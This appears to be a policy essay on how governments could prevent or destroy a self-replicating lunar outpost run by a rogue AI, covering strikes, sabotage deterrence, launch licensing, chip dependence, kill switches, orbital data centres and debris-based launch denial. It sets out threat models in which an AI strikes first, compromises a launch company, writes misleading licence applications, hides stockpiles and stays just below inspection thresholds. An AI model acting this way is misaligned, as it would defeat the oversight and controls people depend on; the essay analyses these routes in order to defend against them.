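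The outpost would have the advantage of height. An object falling to Earth from the Moon arrives at about 11 kilometres a second, with energy equal to about 14 tonnes of TNT per tonne of mass, some 20 times what the same object releases when it falls onto the Moon. Earth's air slows and burns up small objects, which protects cities well against them. A new outpost could do little with its advantage, and shifting a large asteroid would take years, so astronomers would probably notice. A mature outpost that launched thousands of tonnes a year would be much more dangerous. It could also damage satellites, which are fragile and have no air to protect them.

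The threat of retaliation could deter a strike while the outpost was still small enough to destroy. A government able to destroy 50 sites might hold back when there were only 20 because it expected one of them to hit back before it was destroyed, or because copies of the AI on Earth might attack power grids in response. Even a limited ability to retaliate can prevent an attack if the attacker is unwilling to risk the damage. In the nuclear cases, too, a country became safe from attack well before others lost the physical means to bomb it.

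An outpost is safest to attack early, before it can retaliate, but an AI that expected an attack might strike launch sites first. Both sides then have a reason to strike first, as in Fearon's gunslinger problem, and people have more reason to do so each month as the outpost gains the ability to hit Earth.

### Sabotage as a deterrent on Earth

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. To keep the arrangement stable, the three recommend that governments tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what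 happens inside them.

Critics object that nobody knows which stage of a project should trigger sabotage, that progress in software is hard to see from outside, and that a country expecting sabotage would hide and disperse its computers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to the same rivalry and concludes that a state about to fall behind might start a war to stop its rival. On that view, threats of sabotage could help cause the attack they are supposed to make unnecessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends making the United States and its AI industry resilient enough to get through the transition whatever happens, instead of trying to restrict the pace of AI.

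MAIM has two advantages over a threat to strike an outpost. First, it threatens human leaders, who value their countries and can be reached by telephone, whereas an outpost controlled by a rogue AI has no such leader to contact. Second, sabotage on Earth can begin with small steps and take effect within hours or days, so a government can act on moderate evidence and stop if it turns out to be wrong. Weapons built to strike an outpost may arrive years late.

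The idea of small steps is still useful. A government that was suspicious of a lunar factory could demand an inspection, hold back a delivery or jam the factory's communications before it considered destroying anything. Those steps are mild enough to take on the evidence available at six sites. The government would also learn from them whether the owner can still control the factory, which is what it most needs to know.

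### If the AI is also spread across Earth

Destroying an outpost would not eliminate an AI that had copies on Earth. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort options that the United States might attempt alone and quickly if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably.

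Nuclear explosions high above the ground send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and windowless, metal-clad ones cut it about tenfold, so data centres might survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

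Shutting down the internet would be slow and incomplete. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central address directory have their headquarters in the United States, but local copies would keep most traffic moving for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory. Data also travels through more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

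The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. Some programs would multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers such tools speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too. In RAND's exercise, some players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread so far.

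An outpost would make each of these options worse. Shutting down Earth's internet would not affect the Moon, where a complete copy of the AI could wait. A high-altitude explosion needs the atmosphere to produce its electromagnetic pulse, so it would not work against machines on the Moon. If governments used the pulse on Earth first, they could wreck the factories, launch sites and communications they needed to strike the outpost. They would do better to strike the outpost first, if they could do so without provoking the copies on Earth.

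Vermeer left out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy. He concludes that the lack of good technical responses makes it paramount to stop such an AI from spreading, and that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis.

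## Preventing the outpost instead, and comparing the two

Before an outpost could copy itself, someone would have to get its machines approved, launch and land them, and supply them until they needed nothing more from Earth. Governments could intervene at each of these steps, and at the approval step an official would only have to refuse a licence.

Their authority comes from Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires governments to give their companies' activities in space "authorization and continuing supervision". A government that let a company land machines on the Moon and then stopped supervising them would break the treaty. But each government decides for itself what supervision involves.

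### Approving and launching the cargo

A company that launches from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). eCFR's *Requirements to Obtain a Vehicle Operator License*, part of the US code of regulations, requires policy, safety and environmental approval and, in most cases, FAA approval of the cargo. Under eCFR's *Payload review and determination*, the FAA consults the Defense and State Departments and can refuse cargo that would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy or the country's treaty obligations. Applicants must describe the cargo's function, weight and composition, any encryption it uses, and what it will do during its lifetime.

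The FAA could already stop a lunar factory on national security grounds, if it recognised one. It doesn't routinely ask whether the machines could build more machines, which AI would run them, or whether anyone could switch them off, although it may ask for any other information it needs. It also has to decide on each payload separately. If three companies sent a digger, a furnace and a set of 3D printers on three rockets, each would look harmless, and a reviewer would have to consider them together with what was already on the Moon to see that they completed a seed.

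The FAA's check doesn't cover payloads that the US government owns or operates, which would include machinery NASA bought for its Moon base. It also doesn't cover anything that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the Department of Commerce regulates. Tokos (2026) argues in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* that US agencies oversee satellites separately, which lets the industry expand without proper oversight.

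It is even less clear which US agency would supervise a factory after it landed. Several Congresses and administrations have failed to agree on how to authorise space activities that existing law doesn't cover, according to *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization*. The latest proposal, the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026), would give companies one approval process for such activities. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists manufacturing in space, orbital computing and lunar operations as examples. In November the office chose four companies for a trial.

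The certification is meant to speed up approvals. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, it is voluntary, presumes approval, sets officials fixed deadlines and limits the grounds on which they can refuse. Unless those grounds include self-replication, an official who spotted a seed might have no basis for rejecting it.

The launch is the easiest step to control physically because heavy rockets leave from a few large, visible sites. Each tonne landed requires about four tonnes in low orbit, so a 100-tonne seed would need about 400. That is more than an eighth of what the world now launches in a year, enough to raise questions about its purpose. The 7.7-tonne starting set that Metzger and colleagues designed would need only about 31 tonnes in orbit, or 1% of the annual total. If Starship flew 10,000 times a year, even the 100-tonne seed would fill only four of those flights. Launch controls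 are therefore strongest now, when almost nobody has a dangerous payload to launch.

Other governments have little say over a launch. Under Article IX, a state that expects its activity to interfere harmfully with others' peaceful use of space must consult them first, and a state that fears such interference may request consultations. Work can continue during the talks, and no court or agency is responsible for settling the dispute. An outpost that grew quietly in an empty region might not interfere with anyone until it was too late to stop it. Article X only requires governments to consider requests to watch one another's launches.

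### Inspecting it after landing

Once machines are on the Moon, Article XII opens all "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" there to representatives of other states, on a basis of reciprocity. This is a stronger right than most arms-control inspectors have, but nobody can currently use it. An inspector would have to travel to the Moon or send a robot, and the treaty doesn't settle whether a robot counts as a representative. Visitors must give reasonable notice, which would allow an AI to hide a crate or stop a suspicious machine. They could see what the machines were but would learn very little about the software controlling them.

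Article VIII also leaves a gap. The country that registered a launched object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, but a digger made on the Moon from lunar metal was never launched. The article protects the ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body" but doesn't specify who has jurisdiction over them. The government responsible for the company would presumably claim jurisdiction under Article VI, and would probably succeed. But at 99% closure most of the outpost would consist of such machines, and a dispute over who could order their destruction would take time that Earth might not have.

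Governments could avoid much of this by attaching conditions to the launch licence. They could require the company to keep a working stop command and to report how many machines it had and which parts it made on the Moon. Article VI gives them ample grounds for such conditions, but no rule sets them, and governments have no way to check the company's reports without relying on its own data.

The last chance to prevent an outpost from becoming independent is just before it can make everything it needs. Here too only the supervising government has clear authority, and the treaty sets no limit on how self-sufficient a factory may become.

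### Keeping every outpost dependent on Earth

One possible limit is to forbid outposts from making some vital part, so that people on Earth can always stop their growth by withholding it. Computer chips are the obvious choice because they are light, very hard to make, and come from few factories. Governments could write the ban into licences and control exports of chip-making equipment to any site beyond Earth.

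The policy would be cheap at first. Launch to low orbit costs about $1,500 per kilogram, according to Forethought, so if each tonne landed on the Moon requires four tonnes in orbit, landing it would cost around $6 million. A 1,000-tonne outpost with 99% closure needs 10 tonnes of parts from Earth to double, which would cost $60 million to deliver. After a decade of doubling every year, the annual bill would be about $60 billion, or $4 billion even if launch cost only $100 per kilogram. So as the outpost grew, its owner would have more reason to want a lunar chip factory and more influence over the government that had forbidden one.

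A ban on chip-making also fails if the outpost has a large enough store of chips. From the earlier formula for how long a stock lasts, an outpost of mass M and closure c can complete at most k more doublings after deliveries stop if its stock is no larger than

(2^k − 1) · (1 − c) · M

To limit a 1,000-tonne outpost to half a doubling, inspectors would have to keep its stock of imported parts below about 4 tonnes at 99% closure, or 400 kilograms at 99.9%. The closer the outpost came to independence, the smaller the hidden stock that would defeat the policy.

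SpaceX's plan makes this problem worse, because its lunar factories would assemble computing satellites from lunar metal and chips shipped from Earth, and those chips could also run the factories. SpaceX assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, and a server with eight AI chips uses roughly ten kilowatts, so each tonne would contain about ten servers. By the very rough estimate of computing power that Binder uses, ten servers could direct some 300 robots, and the warehouse would hold chips for many satellites. A government that wanted the outpost to stay dependent would do better to have the satellites leave the Moon without chips and receive them in Earth orbit.

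Locks on chips could make a stockpile of them less useful to an AI. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes in the essay *Escape velocity* that orbital data centres be fitted with a remote kill switch before launch. The most cautious version would be a dead man's switch, which turns the hardware off unless people on Earth keep sending permission. On an outpost, chips with this switch would stop working soon after contact ended, however many the AI had stored. But nobody has shown that such a lock would hold against a capable AI with physical access to the chips and years to study them. Leicht also worries that the keys would give a government enormous power over everyone who relied on the machines.

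Cutting off deliveries doesn't remove the AI either. The computers already there would keep working for years, and the AI could spend that time trying to build its own chip factory. A cut-off would only give governments more time to retake or destroy the outpost, which would help only if they had the means to do so.

### Data centres in orbit

Regulators are already making decisions of this kind about satellites. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million Starmind satellites that would run AI in orbit. Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application. The objections described in the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) concerned collisions, debris and the disposal of old satellites, and none concerned people losing control of an AI on board. One country's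 communications regulator made the decision, and The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* objects that no international body had considered whether orbit should be used in this way. It proposes a moratorium on large orbital data centres until there is an international framework.

Whether much of the world's AI moves into orbit depends mainly on the price of launches. Forethought estimated what a gigawatt of computing would cost over five years:

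| Location | Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth | own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Earth | own power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit | launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The cheaper launch figures in the table assume that Starship can fly ten to 25 times before it wears out, and the lower two orbital figures also assume lighter equipment. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, is much less optimistic. It estimates that a gigawatt costs $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on Earth, excluding chips in both cases. This assumes launches at $1,600 per kilogram and satellites like those SpaceX flies now. With launches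 at $30 per kilogram and far better satellites, the orbital figure falls to $15.4 billion. The two studies differ more on how soon satellites will be cheap enough than on what would make them so.

If orbital data centers do become cheap, governments will no longer be able to send people inside. Vishal Sharma, an advocate for AI governance, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* that orbital AI would be hard to shut down, sanction or inspect because no regulator can board a satellite. Forethought also thinks developers might exploit uncertainty about whose rules apply in space.

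Sharma is right about inspection but overstates the gap in the law. Under Article VIII, an American satellite remains under American jurisdiction, and its owner still has offices, bank accounts and launch sites on the ground. Leicht thinks governments would keep their legal power over the satellites but lose most practical ways to intervene. If the company or the AI stopped obeying, the government could try to shoot down its own industry's satellites or hope that the company would still comply with a court order.

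Shooting down a single data center satellite would be fairly easy. According to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, the satellites would fly 500 to 1,002 kilometres up. They cannot be hidden or buried, and several countries have already hit satellites in low orbit. Destroying a whole constellation would be much harder. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite a few million. At $20 million and $2 million, destroying 10,000 satellites would cost $200 billion and replacing them $20 billion. NSDPI adds that a single large station would be far more vulnerable than a constellation, so an AI that expected an attack would have a reason to prefer many small satellites.

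Stopping replacement launches would be cheaper than shooting the satellites. If each satellite lasts five years, a constellation of a million needs 200,000 replacements a year. Leicht expects a Starship to carry a few dozen. At 30 per flight, that is more than 6,000 flights a year, while the FAA's current site approvals allow Starship 145, enough to sustain only about 22,000 satellites. If the FAA grounded the rockets, the constellation would be gone in roughly five years. This would be far too slow to stop an AI that was attacking people on Earth, but it would keep the AI from surviving in orbit indefinitely.

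A lunar factory would remove that control. If the Moon supplied the metal parts and the mass driver launched them, Earth could withhold only chips, and a rogue AI in orbit would have good reason to seek control of the outpost that supplied its hardware. Requiring a tested remote switch on the first few thousand satellites would show whether the locks work while a failure is still tolerable.

Leicht also suggests, with some hesitation, that countries should build anti-satellite weapons on Earth, because otherwise nothing would deter a state or company from doing something reckless with AI in orbit. The weapons would create debris, and Leicht concedes that deploying many of them would make satellites much harder to insure and might ruin the prospect of orbital computing.

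### Could debris close the way to space?

Every rocket bound for the Moon has to pass through the orbits where satellites and their wreckage circle the Earth, and enough wreckage might block every launch. People might then use debris to keep an AI on Earth, or an AI might use it to stop Earth from striking its outpost. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note by Fin Moorhouse, estimates how much debris this would take.

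The expected number of fatal collisions on one launch is

E = n · σ · v · T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to it, and T is how long it spends among them. The rocket gets through with probability e^(−E). Moorhouse estimates that n · v, the rate at which fragments now cross a square metre with enough force to end a mission, is about one in 100 billion per second. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres, climbing through the 1,000 kilometres where most debris lies at 2 kilometres a second, is exposed for 500 seconds. Multiplying these gives E = 5 × 10^(−7), or about 5 fatal collisions in 10 million launches.

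The risk is low because the rocket crosses the danger zone in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays in it for years. Even a severe accident would not raise the risk enough to trap people on Earth. In Kessler syndrome, each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. In Moorhouse's pessimistic version, low orbit becomes 500,000 times as dangerous as it is now. E is then 0.25, about 78% of launches succeed, and it takes 1.28 launches on average to get one through. Hardly any satellites would survive long in those conditions.

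Someone trying to block launches would do better to release fine grains deliberately. Most of the danger comes from pieces between a millimetre and a centimetre across, which are too small to track but large enough to wreck a rocket. Moorhouse estimates that about a million tonnes of debris of that size, all at the worst altitudes, would make launches unfeasible without better shielding. By the note's formulas, a rocket would then take about seven fatal hits on average, and roughly one launch in 900 would succeed. All the satellites, spent rockets and fragments now in orbit weigh about 15,000 tonnes, and launching a million tonnes would take more than 300 years at the present rate.

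Grains exactly a millimetre across would do the same damage with less mass, because there are more of them per tonne. The note gives 58,000 tonnes for an expected 100 hits per launch, but its formula gives 5.8 × 10^8 kilograms, or 580,000 tonnes. The 6,000-tonne figure for ten hits has the same error and should be about 58,000 tonnes.

Another simplification has the opposite effect and could make all these tonnages five times too high. In converting tonnes to hits, Moorhouse counts only the 1,000 kilometres that the rocket itself travels, as though the debris stood still. Debris crossing its path at 10 kilometres a second would hit it about five times as often. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that every grain that hits destroys the rocket, and Moorhouse thinks an attacker might in practice need 10 to 1,000 times as much debris. The figures are all imprecise, but any of them would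 require an enormous operation that could not stay secret.

Shielding makes the attacker's task harder still. The number of launches needed for one success grows exponentially with E, but a shield that stops 99% of dangerous grains cuts 100 expected hits to one. The usual design is a thin outer sheet that shatters a grain before it reaches the wall behind. Moorhouse calculates that, with such a sheet, a wall 0.66 centimetres thick would stop a one-centimetre fragment and add about 10 tonnes to a rocket the size of a Falcon 9. If the grains did not shatter, the wall would have to be about 4.6 centimetres thick and weigh around 75 tonnes. Larger rockets could carry the weight more easily.

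This makes debris a poor way to keep an AI on Earth. A government that filled low orbit with grains would destroy its own satellites, including those that watch for missiles and launches, and would make it harder to send weapons against any outpost that already existed. Grains of 1 to 5 millimetres fall out of a 500-kilometre orbit within days to months, so the government would have to keep replacing them. An AI that wanted to leave could build a shielded rocket.

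Debris would also be a poor defence for an outpost. Launching sand from the Moon takes much less energy than launching it from Earth, but something has to slow the sand when it arrives or it swings past Earth and out again. Moorhouse considers letting it graze the atmosphere 10 to 20 times over three to six months, on orbits of about 10 days each. Each grain would slow by a different amount, so nearly all the sand would miss low orbit. The outpost could instead send steerable craft that released the sand after braking, but it would need as many craft as an attacker on Earth would need rockets. People would have months to see them coming and strike.

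The threat would still affect how Earth kept its weapons. A weapon waiting 90 days in low orbit would be exposed about 15,000 times as long as a rocket passing through. Even with an area of only one square metre, it would take about 150 times as many hits, or about 39 in Moorhouse's worst accidental case. Governments should therefore keep the weapons on the ground until they are ready to send them to their targets.

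An AI would probably do better to attack the launch sites, or the rockets as they climbed, than to use debris. Moorhouse didn't study those methods but thinks they could be far more effective.

### Comparing prevention with a strike

| | Prevention | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Things to watch | every heavy launch, delivery of vital parts and lunar factory | every site, on every body the outpost has reached |
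| Warning time | from the licence application, often months or years before launch | none before the outpost exists, and it may already be growing |
| Cost of a false alarm | a delayed or cancelled delivery | a destroyed factory, and perhaps a war |
| Who must agree | nearly every state that can launch heavy cargo | one state with enough weapons, though its rivals may retaliate |
| Cost of one failure | an outpost that Earth may still be able to strike | an outpost that has been warned and may be out of reach |

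The difference in false alarms affects how soon a government can act. Suppose that acting prevents a loss B if the threat is real and causes a loss C if it isn't. A government that believes the threat is real with probability p should act when p · B is greater than (1 − p) · C, which means when

p > C/(B + C)

If a mistaken strike would do as much harm as a real outpost, the government should wait until it is more than 50% sure the outpost is real before striking. If mistakenly refusing to deliver parts would do a hundredth as much harm, it should refuse once it is about 1% sure. These figures for harm are invented, and a real outpost might do far more harm than any mistake. But however much harm an outpost would do, prevention can begin on much weaker evidence than a strike, and governments will have only weak evidence while an outpost is small. A threat to withhold a shipment is also easier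 to believe than a threat to bomb a company's factory, since officials regularly withhold export licences.

Prevention also means that people never have to find a hidden seed or guess what an AI would do after an attack, and each payload they refuse leaves one fewer to search for on the Moon.

One argument for relying on a strike is that prevention has to work every year. If the controls had a 2% chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure in 30 years would be about 45%. A strike force would be needed only after a failure, and it would work even against an outpost that an AI had seized from a fully licensed company. It wouldn't restrict anyone's business in the meantime, and one government could build it without waiting for the others.

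Prevention also needs wide agreement, because if the United States refused a payload, its owner could look for another launching state. For now there are few others. In November 2026 the United States made 12 launches, China 11 and Russia three. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's heavy rockets, but it would be harder to maintain later, because many countries could build new launch sites. Leicht encourages middle-sized democracies, including Norway, New Zealand and Canada, to build them, partly because companies may want to escape the US government. That advice makes sense for those countries, but following it would increase the number of governments that have to agree on which payloads to allow.

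Some people would also lose from a firm rule against self-sufficient factories, although the near-term loss looks small. Orbital data centres could launch complete from Earth, so keeping chip-making on Earth would not prevent the saving they offer, which in Forethought's central case is only about 7% compared with a data centre connected to the grid. But the rule might eventually mean giving up an industry much larger than Earth's. Companies would press for exceptions, and countries that had joined the agreement would watch for signs that others were cheating.

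The most serious objection is that an AI might already control the launch company. The FAA depends heavily on what applicants tell it, and the AI could write the application. Moorhouse notes that SpaceX inspects everything its rockets carry, but that check is worthless if the company's systems are compromised. An official at the launch site who opened the container would be harder to fool, and a government could still close the site. But the government would have to suspect something first, and it would be under great pressure not to ground one company's rockets when they carry about four-fifths of the world's launch mass.

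A strike has the same problem, since it would need many of those rockets. An AI that took over SpaceX would defeat the controls on the company's cargo and also remove most of the means of attacking its outpost. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either policy as a backup for the other without asking what could cause both to fail.

### Using both

Suppose controls stopped nine founding attempts out of ten, and a strike destroyed half of the outposts that got through. If the two failed independently, only 5% of attempts would leave a surviving outpost. If both relied on a single launch company, the figure could be nearer 10%, because attempts that got past the controls would often disable the strike too. A strike force would therefore be worth much more if it had its own rockets and crews and used computers that the AI company had never touched, and it would have to be ready in advance.

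The Outer Space Treaty limits what such a force could look like. Article IV keeps nuclear weapons on Earth and forbids testing any type of weapon on the Moon, which rules out even non-nuclear trials on empty ground. A government could probably still practise the launch and the flight, as long as it hit nothing. Any party can withdraw from the treaty, but only after a year's notice. An outpost that doubled yearly would double in that time, and the announcement would warn the AI. It would be better for the spacefaring states to agree on an exception for an outpost that nobody controls before one exists.

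They could also agree on thresholds that trigger a response. A second self-sufficient site is a good candidate, because until then one successful attack would destroy the outpost. In the earlier base case, Earth could destroy up to 50 sites, and an outpost with two sites would reach that number after 4.6 doublings. If a force could arrive within three months, people would have 4.4 years to decide if the outpost doubled yearly, but less than two months if it doubled monthly. If the weapons took three years to build and deliver, people would have 1.6 years to decide with yearly doubling. With monthly doubling, the weapons would arrive too late even if people decided immediately.

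A threshold set at the second site would therefore be too late for fast growth, and governments would need earlier ones with milder consequences. If chip-making equipment were discovered, for example, governments could stop all deliveries until inspectors had seen it. An owner that failed to demonstrate its stop command could lose its launch licence, and sending a seed to another body without approval could put the strike force on alert. None of these responses would require proof that an AI had gone rogue. The company would know the consequences in advance and, if it were still in control, could comply.

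An AI that knew the thresholds could stay just below them by running one site with no chip factory. It could pass each inspection and keep its customers supplied while its industry and stockpiles grew, then exceed all the thresholds at once. A complex of 10,000 tonnes with a large stock of chips could become dozens of sites within a couple of years. Any agreement would therefore have to limit stocks and total productive mass as well as the number of sites, and the limits on stocks and mass would cost companies the most.
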